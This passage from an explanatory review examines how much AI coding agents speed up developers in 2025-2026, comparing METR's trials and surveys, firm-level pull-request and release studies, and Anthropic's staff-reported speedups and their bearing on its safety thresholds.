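| Lower pay makes both kinds of refusal more likely | Too small |
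| Developers leave tasks unfinished when they can't use AI | Too small if they give up on the hardest ones |
| Developers do other work while an agent runs | Too small if they count that time, too large if they ignore the cost of switching |
| The finished work differs in quality | Either way |

METR considers the missing developers and the missing tasks the most serious problems. Of the developers it surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR thinks that only a minority of tasks were missing.

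Even a few missing tasks can hide most of the gain. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 60 minutes by hand. With AI, seven take 57 minutes each and three take 15 minutes each.

| | By hand | With AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten tasks | 600 minutes | 444 minutes | 26% |
| The seven she submits | 420 minutes | 399 minutes | 5% |

If she withholds the three tasks on which AI helps most, the measured saving is 5% instead of 26%. Random assignment can't correct this, because it applies only to the tasks she submits. If only one of the ten tasks were like this, the true saving would be 12%, and withholding that task would still reduce the measured saving to 5%.

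Withheld tasks can also create a false perception gap. If this developer tells an interviewer that AI saves her 26% of her time, she is right about her work as a whole. But researchers who compare her answer with the 5% they measured would conclude that she overestimates the savings by 21 percentage points.

The distortion depends on how well developers can predict where AI will help. They withheld tasks on which they expected AI to save a lot of time, but in the first trial, AI neither slowed developers down nor sped them up much on the third of tasks with the largest forecast savings. If developers were still that over-optimistic, including the withheld tasks would have raised the estimated speedup by less than they thought.

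It also matters whether anyone would have done the withheld tasks by hand. In *Formal Uplift* (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill show that the time saved on tasks people take up only because AI made them quick can overstate the gain in value without limit. One of them began building personal apps with Claude Code only once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app in one attempt. Compared with building them by hand, he saved months of work, but he had built almost no such apps before, which suggests they weren't worth much to him. If the three withheld tasks in the example are like this, 26% is still the correct saving on the developer's current work, but 5% is the better estimate for the work she did before AI.

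When developers choose tasks to submit to the trial, they know they have an even chance of having to do each one without AI. METR suggests that they therefore pick a mix somewhere between what they would do without AI and what they would do with it. The tasks in the trial may then not represent either kind of work very well.

METR believes that lower pay contributed to the refusals but that higher expectations of AI were the main reason. Since the pay and the tools changed at the same time, the trial can't separate their effects. The pay cut may also have changed who took part in ways unrelated to AI, for example by putting off developers with well-paid work elsewhere.

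Unfinished tasks were a minor problem in the first trial, but in the second, some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned without it. If developers gave up on the hardest of these tasks, AI looks less helpful than it was. Adjusting for the developers' forecasts helps only if they had expected those tasks to be hard.

Agents also make it less clear what a developer should record as working time. Suppose a task would take her an hour by hand. She instead spends 10 minutes instructing an agent, works on something else for 40 minutes while it runs, and then spends 10 minutes checking the result. AI seems to have saved no time if she reports the full hour, but two thirds of the time if she reports 20 minutes. The shorter figure is more accurate, but it leaves out any time she loses by switching between tasks.

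A trial that treats tasks one at a time may also miss part of the gain from running several agents at once. In a note on Claude Code transcripts from seven of its staff, METR estimated the largest time savings for the person who ran the most agents in parallel. He ran 2.3 main agents on average, and his estimated speedup on work with Claude Code was about 12x. His colleagues averaged 1.5 or fewer, and their estimated speedups were between 2x and 6x. Seven people are too few to show that running more agents caused the difference, and some of the extra work may have had little value.

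Some developers said that the quality of their code, or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI. Comparing times therefore understates AI's benefit if they wrote more tests with it, and overstates the benefit if they accepted worse code.

METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound on AI's true effect on these developers. That is a reasonable judgment about the direction of the bias, but the intervals are so wide that the trial could still by chance have overestimated the saving, even if the missing tasks lowered the estimate.

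### Differences between tasks and between developers

METR published the data, so others could check whether AI helped much more with some tasks than with others. If it helped equally with all tasks, withholding some would hardly matter. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) first estimated the effect for all developers together and found that tasks took 6% less time with AI, but it gives no margin of error. Averaging METR's two published estimates, weighted by their precision, also gives about 6%, with a range from roughly 17% less time to 5% more.

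TFD then divided the tasks by how much time developers had expected AI to save. AI reduced the time taken by 12% on tasks where they had expected it to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. This is consistent with the idea that developers can partly predict where AI helps, and that the tasks they withhold are therefore ones where it would save more time.

But the evidence for this is weak. TFD first tried using the forecast savings directly, got odd results, and then chose the one-hour threshold after finding that higher thresholds produced larger differences. Choosing a threshold this way tends to exaggerate the difference. AI also can't save an hour on a task that takes 40 minutes, so the threshold separates long tasks from short ones, and the 12% may partly reflect task length.

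TFD used a model that estimates a separate effect for each developer but also draws on the whole group's results. In this model, the largest estimated time saving for any developer was 25%, and the average was 7%.

TFD also roughly estimates what the trial might have found if no tasks or developers were missing. It assumes that half of them are missing and that those resemble the most favorable cases in the data. Adding the seven-point difference between the two kinds of task for the missing half raises the overall saving to about 10%. The same adjustment to the top developer's saving gives a little under 30%, and the average of the two results is about 20%.

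TFD deliberately uses assumptions that favor a large effect and does not present the 20% as a best guess. It assumes that half of the tasks are missing, while METR thinks a minority are. But the missing tasks could have larger time savings than any in the data. Finishing a task in two hours instead of 20 saves 90% of the time, and no analysis of the submitted tasks can show how common such cases were.

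### What refusal to work without AI reveals

A developer who refuses to work without AI may be much faster with it, may find the work more pleasant, or may wrongly believe that AI saves time. The survey answers don't show which of these reasons apply, because developers said only that they did not want to do some tasks without AI.

The pay gives some idea of how strongly they felt. At $50 an hour, a developer who spends 20 hours on a task instead of two earns another $900. If she withholds the task to avoid the chance of having to do it without AI, she must value the 18 hours at more than $900, dislike working by hand, or both. This is good evidence that she expects AI to save her a lot of time, but she could be wrong about how much.

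Ruben Bloom had already withheld tasks in the first trial, when AI was slowing most participants down. Developers can therefore withhold tasks even when AI gives no average speedup, although better tools make a real speedup a more likely reason in the second trial than in the first.

Participants' comments to METR suggest that comfort played a part. One of the original developers felt torn about returning and wanted to help, but added, "I really like using AI!" Another compared doing too much by hand to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. An Uber is both faster and less tiring than walking, so this developer may have preferred AI for its speed as well as its ease.

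Not everyone finds AI-assisted work more pleasant. One commenter on Bloom's post argued that programmers would want AI even if it slowed them down, because it spares them from typing changes they have already worked out. Another replied that many programmers enjoy writing code much more than reviewing it.

Forecasts for the withheld tasks could help separate the explanations. If developers mainly cared about speed, they would withhold only the tasks on which they expected AI to save a lot of time. If they cared about ease, they would also withhold tedious tasks on which they expected to save little time. METR has forecasts only for the tasks that developers submitted. Even if it had forecasts for the withheld tasks, it would have to time developers doing some of them by hand to find out whether the forecasts were right.

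Asking people what they would pay to keep AI has similar limits. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for one month. METR considers this weak evidence. An AI model had estimated the salaries, and some respondents named sums above their estimated pay. Employers also get much of the benefit of faster work, so an employee's answer may be a poor measure of that benefit.

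METR suggests taking away some respondents' access to AI for a month, so that their answers have consequences, and asking how much they would give up to keep other tools. People would then take the questions more seriously, but their answers would still reflect how much they believe AI helps them, along with any pleasure or relief they get from using it.

### The alternatives METR proposed

METR listed six ways to continue studying AI's effect on productivity. One is to keep the basic design but run shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. If this persuaded reluctant developers to take part, researchers could also see whether those developers gain more from AI than the ones who join readily. The drawback is the cost, which rises as AI improves. At the first trial's rate of $150 an hour, a task that takes two hours with AI would cost $300, but the same task would cost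 $3,000 if it took 20 hours without AI. A short experiment also can't include projects that take weeks.

Researchers could instead assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part, because they could have to give up AI completely. The results would also be less precise, because differences in skill between developers would no longer largely cancel out.

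Giving everyone the same task, as Peng and colleagues did in 2022, prevents developers from choosing only tasks that suit them. They can still decline to take part, and a shared task can't draw on each developer's knowledge of her own project. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 experts who had run experiments on AI assistance in several fields, and found a general conflict between realism and control. Short, closely supervised experiments make it easier to attribute a result to AI, but we may learn little from them about how people use it over months.

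METR also plans to use records of ordinary work, which don't require anyone to give up AI, but the results can be uncertain. In its analysis of 5,305 transcripts from seven of its own staff, an AI model estimated how long each task would have taken by hand, which gave each person a speedup factor between about 1.5x and 13x. METR had checked the model against only 34 human estimates. The model's estimates were typically off by a factor of two or three and tended to be longer than the human ones. In a sample of eight pull requests, nearly half the work was work the staff member would not have done without AI. METR treats the speedup factors as a rough upper limit.

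Better questionnaires are easy to run, but they still rely on the beliefs that researchers are trying to check. METR hopes to improve them by wording questions carefully and studying how people spend their time. It is also building more tests of what agents can do without human help. These tests need no volunteers, but an agent's success rate doesn't measure how much time a developer saves once she has to choose the task, explain it and check the result.

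Any experiment that compares AI with no AI also has to define "no AI" and enforce it. Paskov and colleagues report that this is getting harder as AI becomes part of ordinary software. One expert pointed out that people in a drug trial's control group usually can't get the drug, whereas people in an AI trial can easily open a chatbot. Researchers can monitor participants or restrict their computers, but that makes the experiment less like their usual work. Bowley doubts that a controlled experiment is still practical when everyone uses AI.

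Companies could provide a comparison without asking anyone to give up a tool. One of the experts suggested studying products that companies introduce in stages, since some employees already get access later than others. If the order has nothing to do with who would benefit most, the employees still waiting can serve as a control group. But where everyone already has a coding agent, those employees would be using an older AI, not working by hand. The same applies to the pilot in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), which randomly assigned each person one of two AI models. Such comparisons can measure how much a new model improves on an old one, but researchers would still need a reliable estimate of how the old one compared with no AI to work out the total saving.

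## Reported and measured gains from coding agents in 2026

Because few developers were still willing to give up AI for an experiment, researchers in 2026 mostly either asked people how much AI helped or counted their output. Both methods showed gains, but people usually reported larger gains than researchers measured, and the measured gains were much smaller for finished software than for code.

### What technical workers reported

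METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Academics and PhD students were the largest group, with 129 people, followed by software engineers (87), researchers (71) and founders or managers (48). On average, respondents had been programming for 12 years but using coding agents for only seven months. The median respondent reported a speedup of 3x.

METR asked respondents three questions about value: how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves working without AI their team would need to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The medians ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

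Answers to the questions about months and fractions didn't match well. METR had expected them to, because someone who would produce half as much value in a month without AI should need two months without it to produce what they now produce in one. METR also expected higher answers to the question about copies, because dividing work among several people takes extra effort, but the results didn't clearly show this. The answers were still moderately correlated. Respondents seem to have had a general sense of how much AI helped them rather than a precise figure.

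METR also asked one of the value questions about the year before and the year after, and the median answers were 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and 2.5x for March 2027. METR notes that the 2025 figure roughly matches the speedup that developers in its first trial believed they were getting at the time, although AI was slowing them down. The survey respondents may have been doing work that suited AI better, but if not, they still remember early 2025 too favourably.

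Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, although the rate was much higher among its own staff and their contacts. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code. People who are enthusiastic about AI, or who have thought about it a lot, may have been more likely to finish a long survey. METR removed ten people for inconsistent answers, and about two-thirds of respondents gave at least one answer that its checks flagged. It warns that the median speedup of 3x could change with a stricter or looser filter.

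METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR leans towards the explanation that the staff knew about its first trial and had corrected their estimates. But they may have corrected too far, or their jobs may offer fewer chances to switch to work where AI adds a lot of value.

METR also examined the seven people who claimed a gain of at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work by two and was confident that both had overstated their gain. It was suspicious of two more, whose accounts did not match what it thought agents could do. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this had increased the quantity of work more than its value. The remaining two gave too little information to judge.

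METR therefore couldn't confirm any of the seven claims, but such extreme answers are a poor guide to the typical answer. METR finds the averages plausible, though it suspects people might have given lower figures if they had thought about the questions for longer.

### How a large speedup can add little value

METR expected the answers about speed to be higher than those about value, because people with AI take on work they would never have done by hand. In one of its examples, an academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. If AI doesn't help with the other 36 hours, the week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours by hand, so her speedup is 156 ÷ 40, or 3.9x.

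Without AI, she would have spent those four hours on something else. Suppose that other work would have been worth as much as any other four hours of her week, and the website is worth 50% more. Then the value of her week has risen by only 5%. She can truthfully report a speedup of 3.9x, but an employer would be wrong to conclude that she now does the work of four people.

METR had expected many cases like this and was surprised that the answers on speed and value didn't differ more. Perhaps few respondents had changed their work that much. They may also have found it hard to think about value separately from speed, in which case their answers about value are too high.

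Asking about value avoids counting the website as 116 hours saved, but respondents still have to imagine a month without AI. The median of 2x is therefore a belief rather than a measurement, though it is better defined than the median of 3x.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company set its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

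The company's average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not have caused all of the increase, because over the same period the company's code grew, its review process changed, and everyone was under pressure to merge more.

To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after she started using Cursor or Claude Code. They then adjusted for the change over the same months among coworkers whose use of AI had not changed. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 40, while similar coworkers go from 20 to 27. Her output has doubled and theirs has grown to 1.35 times its earlier level, so the estimated effect of AI is 2 ÷ 1.35, or about 1.48x.

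The main estimate from this method is 1.46x at the level of AI use that developers had reached by April 2026. If developers worked the same hours and their pull requests stayed the same size, that would mean 32% less time per pull request, compared with 52% less for the raw doubling. So a manager who looked only at the company's totals could easily credit AI with more of the increase than it caused.

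The company did not choose at random who started using AI, or when. Early adopters had been far more productive than their colleagues before they adopted it. Comparing each developer with her own past removes lasting differences like that, but a developer might start using AI in the same month she becomes keener to meet the target.

The 1.46x consists of an immediate rise of about 12% when a developer adopts AI and a larger gain that grows as she uses it more. The evidence for the larger part is weaker, because developers who get more done also accumulate more AI-written code. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI, estimate average effects of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods underestimate AI's effect because they treat the company-wide surge of early 2026 as an effect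 of the date rather than of AI.

The estimated gain was 1.51x three months after adoption and 1.99x after nine. This fits Willison's suspicion that the developers in METR's first trial had too little practice, since most of them had no more than 50 hours, far less than nine months of work. But better models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, also came out during those months. To separate the two effects, He and colleagues looked for a jump in output after each release. They found an equally large jump after August 2025, when no new model had come out, so they could not tell how much of the gain came from practice and how much from better models.

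Developers are unlikely to have met the target only on paper. The easiest way to do that would have been to split work into smaller pull requests, but the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The increase was not just routine maintenance, because new features and bug fixes grew faster than pull requests as a whole, although some of the fixes may have repaired faults in AI-written code. Developers also worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. None of these checks measures how much the additional code was worth.

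Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones. The 12% rise could be chance, but the difference between the two was statistically significant. *Vibe Coding* proposes that AI helps on new code and that its benefit shrinks or reverses on mature code, which would explain much of the disagreement between studies. The company's records support the first claim and are consistent with the second. But the company's newer repositories also use more modern programming languages and tools, so the code's age may not be the reason for the difference.

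The company couldn't review code as fast as its developers produced it. Total pull requests rose 3.1x, partly because more people contributed, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5x. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

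Some of the increase in merged work therefore depended on people checking less of it. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality but doesn't rule out slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

Average spending on Claude Code also rose, from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The April figure works out to roughly $19 per pull request, excluding salaries. Because the company put no limit on this spending, encouraged experiments and had many new repositories, he and his colleagues regard their result as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

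He and colleagues describe research at Microsoft by Heilman and colleagues that found a similar figure for a much larger group of 16,223 engineers. Each engineer produced about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most. This is only an association, because AI use may increase output, but busy weeks may also lead people to use more AI.

### How much of the extra code becomes software

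Pull request counts don't show whether the extra code reaches users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the work of more than 100,000 GitHub developers through successive stages of production. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers and compared the two groups' activity around the time of adoption.

Autocomplete raised the number of commits by 40%. Adding interactive coding agents brought the total increase to 140%, and adding autonomous ones brought it to 180%. But the gain shrank at later stages. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, developers with AI started 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases (versions of a program made available for use).

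| Stage | Increase with AI | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 180% | 2.8x |
| Projects | 50% | 1.5x |
| Releases | 30% | 1.3x |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to work that people still have to do between writing code and releasing it. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, more of one is useless without more of the other.

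A simplified model shows how strong a limit 0.25 implies. Suppose that releases depend equally on the amount of code written, C, and on human work such as design and testing, H, each measured relative to its level before AI:

releases = (½ × C^−3 + ½ × H^−3)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 is 1 − 1/0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If AI raises C to 2.8 and people do the same amount of other work, releases rise by 24%. Even with unlimited AI-written code, they would rise by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption for illustration, but with an elasticity this low, writing code faster soon stops helping unless the human work speeds up too.

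Releases are also an imperfect measure of value, since one release can contain more improvements than another. To see how people use the software, Demirer and colleagues looked at four large app marketplaces and found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage. People have limited time for apps, so better ones could replace worse ones without raising the total. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a claim that AI has doubled the value of what app developers produce.

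Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar decline inside companies. They used records from the analytics company Jellyfish covering 718 firms and about 300 million events, such as code changes, completed tasks and meetings, from January 2021 to March 2026. Firms adopted AI at different times, partly because security checks and legal approval took longer at some firms. They compared firms that had adopted AI with firms that had not yet done so or never did.

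Assistants that suggest code had small effects, and only the 9% rise in commits was statistically significant. Agents had larger effects. Firms that adopted them added 30% more lines of code and made 20% more commits and 23% more pull requests.

Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting the tasks and larger projects that firms marked as complete in Jira, a program for tracking work. Neither count rose significantly after firms adopted agents, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Bigger tasks could have hidden a real gain, so Chen and Stratton also predicted how long each task would take an engineer. The average predicted time did not change.

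A firm could also benefit by doing the same work with fewer people. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment, but their estimate for engineers is too imprecise to rule out declines of up to 13.8%. If a firm cut its engineering staff by 10% and completed as much work as before, each engineer would be finishing 11% more, and that gain could go undetected in both measurements.

Much of the gain from agents appears to be lost in code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments and a larger share of changes needed revision. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* suggests why. Project maintainers would have declined to merge roughly half of the changes by recent agents that passed all the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real coding problems. If developers submit many such changes, reviewers have to work out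 which ones are good enough to merge.

Agents raised commits by 20% in one study, while AI tools raised them by 180% in another. The 20% is Chen and Stratton's estimate of the effect of a whole firm adopting agents, including employees who rarely or never used them. If half of a firm's engineers used agents and the rest were unaffected, an average rise of 20% would mean a 40% rise among users. The 180% includes the earlier gains from autocomplete and interactive agents. These differences probably don't explain the whole gap. Developers on GitHub may also do more work on new projects of their own, where AI seems to help most.

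### Estimates from transcripts and comparisons between models

METR estimated speedups of about 1.5x to 13x from 5,305 of its staff's Claude Code transcripts, which is closer to what people report in surveys. But these estimates are a rough upper limit, because they cover only work that staff gave to Claude Code, some of which staff would otherwise have skipped.

The same problem can distort estimates for a whole economy. METR discusses Tamkin and McCrory (2025), who estimated that the Claude chatbot raises productivity by about 17%. They found that people regularly used Claude for tasks making up about 11% of wage-weighted work, and that it cut the time for those tasks by 80%, a 5x speedup. A standard economic formula then gives 0.11 × ln(5), or about 0.17.

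METR objects that each of these tasks covers many smaller jobs. People choose to give Claude the jobs it does quickly, and may take on more of them because they have become quick. A fivefold speedup on the jobs in the transcripts could therefore mean a much smaller speedup on the whole task. The same objection applies to a developer who remembers the work she gave to an agent and assumes the rest of her week sped up as much.

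A fixed task avoids this difficulty because participants can't choose work that suits AI. In a pilot that METR published in November 2026, all participants tried to speed up the same script for fine-tuning, which means training an existing AI model further on new data. Each participant was randomly assigned to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, a newer model from the same company, and had eight hours of active working time.

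People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of about 1.8x at equal quality. Few kinds of software work have such a clear score, so the method would be harder to apply to designing a feature or tidying up old code.

The 1.8x figure compares two AI models, so it can't confirm or refute anyone's belief about how much AI as a whole speeds up their work. Assuming the gains multiply, if Opus 4.6 had made people 1.5x as fast as working by hand, Fable 5 would make them 2.7x as fast. If Opus 4.6 had slowed them to 0.9x, Fable 5 would make them 1.6x as fast. The pilot is compatible with either case, but it does show that an estimate for one model may be far too low for its successor, at least on this task.

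The LessWrong forum post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a way to compare work with and without AI that doesn't require anyone to do the tasks by hand. Researchers would estimate how long a set of tasks takes without AI, then time people doing them with the newest agent. One suggested task is writing a basic JavaScript interpreter, estimated to take 80 hours by hand. Testing a new model on 50 tasks that each take an hour with AI would cost about $10,000. Developers' time with AI would be measured instead of recalled, but their time without it would still be a guess, and any error in that guess would carry over in full to the calculated speedup.

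### Comparing the reports with the measurements

The 2026 studies differ widely in how well they can test a self-reported speedup.

| Evidence | Result | Can it test a self-reported speedup? |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, pull requests per developer | 1.46x | Roughly, if hours and the size of pull requests stay the same |
| Demirer and colleagues, releases | 1.3x | No, but it can test claims about finished software |
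| Chen and Stratton, tasks completed by a firm | At most 1.12x | No, but it can test claims about a firm's output |
| METR, transcripts from seven staff | 1.5x to 13x | Partly, but an AI model estimated the time by hand |
| METR, Fable 5 against Opus 4.6 | 1.8x | No, because both groups had AI |

The results for releases and completed tasks are best compared with the survey's answers about value. Both are below the median of 2x, and the result for completed tasks is below even the smallest median of 1.4x. The survey asked about individuals, whose work can be valuable in ways that neither count includes, such as better research. But if most developers' work had doubled in value, we would expect to see more of that gain in what their companies finish and what people use.

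Subtracting the measured speedup from the reported one would give an almost meaningless estimate of the perception gap. The reported factor of 3x means 67% less time and the measured factor of 1.46x means 32% less, a difference of 35 percentage points. But the survey covered researchers and academics as well as developers, and they answered about all their work. The company's developers had a target for pull requests, and some may have used other AI tools before they adopted Cursor or Claude Code. In that case, the measured gain would be smaller than the full effect of AI.

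The review by Wittig and colleagues compares opinions and measurements across many more studies. Results based on perceptions were positive more often than objective results and negative less often (6.7% compared with 14.3%). Results were also more often positive when researchers reported only a general tendency (81.5%) than when they evaluated them statistically (53.9%).

The difference between perceived and objective results is unlikely to be due to chance alone (p < 0.05), but Wittig and colleagues call the test exploratory. It treats all results as independent, even though one paper could contribute several.

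METR points out that most of the experiments took place in 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys date from 2025 or later, when AI could do much more on its own. The higher numbers in the surveys may therefore partly reflect better tools. The large studies of 2026 reduce this problem because their records extend into the period of capable agents, and they still find smaller gains than survey respondents reported. But the records show what developers did and don't include their estimates of how much AI had helped.

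No large study appears to have measured both the believed and the actual effect of current agents on the same developers. METR's first trial measured both, but with sixteen developers and the tools of early 2025. Whether developers overestimate their gains could also depend on how output is measured. Using their less strict model, He and colleagues estimated a rise of about 1.8x in pull requests and 2.2x in changed lines of code at the company they studied. A developer there who believed that AI had doubled her output would be overestimating the gain in pull requests but underestimating the gain in changed lines.

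## How AI companies estimate their own speedup

AI companies' estimates of how much AI speeds up their staff can affect decisions about safety. If AI helps researchers finish the next model sooner, the company has less time to test it and prepare safeguards. Anthropic watches for this acceleration and has used surveys of its staff as evidence. But its staff can't tell how long their work would have taken without AI any better than other developers can.

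Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic reaches the threshold when its models improve twice as fast as their best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. It also reaches the threshold if it expects such a pace. Surveys usually collect employees' estimates of how much more they get done themselves. Much of the disagreement about Anthropic's speedup is over how to convert between individual output and the pace of model improvement.

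### What the staff reported

| Date | Who answered | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | About 1.5x on average |
| Claude Opus 4.5 system card, November 2025 | A small group of heavy users | Median 2x, average over 3x |
| Claude Opus 4.6 system card, February 2026 | 16 employees | Median 2x, average 2.5x |
| March 2026 | 130 employees from research teams | Median about 4x |
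| October 2026 | Staff voting in informal polls | Average about 12x |

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model, describing its abilities and safety test results. The Opus 4.5 figures come from a thread that wunan quotes in *wunan's shortform*. The thread's author suspected that the figures were inflated. For Opus 4.6, individual answers ranged from 1.3x to 8x. With only 16 people, a few enthusiasts can change the average a lot.

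Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a much lower figure on a podcast at about the same time, in February 2026. He put the total speedup from coding models at perhaps 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. That is compatible with a median of 2x, because an employee who gets twice as much done may still have to wait for computing time, a colleague's decision or the end of a training run.

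The March 2026 poll was about Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, respondents estimated their output with the model compared with having no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. This wording should exclude work that people take on only because AI has made it quick. Anthropic gives an example of such work from April 2026, when Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years.

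Anthropic expects the true gain in March was somewhat lower than 4x. It notes that many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases, and cites METR's research on developers who overestimate how much AI helps them. It still considers the overall claim plausible.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, questions what the 4x figure means. Read straightforwardly, it means that Anthropic would be equally well off if its technical staff had no AI but could each do four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood considers this very unlikely and guesses that the real figure was about 1.55x. An employee could also answer "4x" because her current tasks would take four times as long without AI, which is a weaker claim.

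### A survey as evidence of safety

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic also used a staff survey to argue that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed this argument in May 2026 and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

METR objected to the sample size, Anthropic's framing of the questions and the coarseness of the answer options. It also cited its own earlier research showing how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. If the survey was as small as the one in the Opus 4.6 system card, that answer would be 6% of the total.

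METR also thought that Anthropic's argument overlooked the danger that AI could contribute to a catastrophe by substantially speeding up research, well before it could do all of the research itself. Employees might be right that a model can't replace a researcher even if the same model makes researchers twice as fast.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in the most important fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It recommended larger surveys with different framing and finer answer options, along with other evidence that could reveal acceleration earlier.

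METR objects that employees' survey answers are poorly calibrated. A survey that found little acceleration would be especially reassuring if employees always overestimated AI's help, but a safety case that relies on their answers fails if they underestimate it.

### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic also reports that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from a few percent before Claude Code came out in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity rather than quality. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* adds that nobody had audited the figures, which Anthropic published days after filing to go public.

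Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculated what eight times the code would mean for a researcher's total output. He assumes that output depends on code and on everything else a researcher does, such as thinking, writing and planning experiments:

output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. Kwa sets it at 0.5, roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. If researchers produce 8 times as much code and the same amount of other work, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5 × 1^0.5, or 2.83x. The result depends heavily on β. The gain would be 1.9x if coding took up 30% of researchers' time, and 4.3x if it took up 70%.

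The formula also uses a fixed value for how easily code can substitute for other work, so Kwa repeats the calculation with different elasticities of substitution. Between 0.5 and 2, the gain stays between 2.75x and 2.91x. At 0.5, extra code adds little value, so researchers would write eight times as much only if AI had made coding about 23 times as fast, which would leave them much more time for other work. At 2, extra code is worth more, but a smaller coding speedup is enough to explain the eightfold increase.

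This assumes that the new code is as useful per line as the old, but AI may write more lines to do the same thing. Kwa looked at the ten developers in METR's first trial who had finished changes both with and without AI, and estimated that they wrote 1.83 times as many lines with it, though the plausible range was wide, from 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing the 8x increase in code by 1.83 leaves a 4.4x increase, which lowers the gain to about 2.1x.

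Researchers may also write code that works but hardly matters. Kwa has seen colleagues at METR build a tool to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check. In a version of the model where AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code, the gain is between 2.33x and 2.66x. If the model also accounts for the longer code, the gain falls to between 1.84x and 2.08x.

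Others at METR disagree with Kwa. Nate Rush, who helped lead the first trial, agrees that a single researcher could plausibly be twice as productive but thinks Kwa concludes too much from one measure. Rush suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as long and that about half of it might have very little value. We can put each assumption into Kwa's basic formula:

| Assumption about the new code | Useful code compared with before | Gain in output |
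|---|---|---|
| As useful per line as the old code | 8x | 2.8x |
| 1.83 times as long for the same function | 4.4x | 2.1x |
| 1.5 times as long, and half of it nearly worthless | 2.7x | 1.6x |

Kwa replies that longer code can't explain most of the increase. Code per person was already 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI probably wrote most of it, and then rose to 5.8 times and later 8 times that level. In his experience, the newer models don't write much longer code than their predecessors. But he concedes that code could become bloated if AI produces so much that people stop reading it.

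The weakest assumption is that researchers divide their time to best advance their research. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort in software production. If the same value applied to code and other work at Anthropic, Kwa's formulas would imply that coding is about 270 times as fast as before and takes up less than 2% of researchers' time. Kwa rejects these figures as implausible and infers that code must be a better substitute for other work. Alternatively, researchers may be writing more code than is useful, and their output may have risen by only about a quarter, as in the earlier model of software releases.

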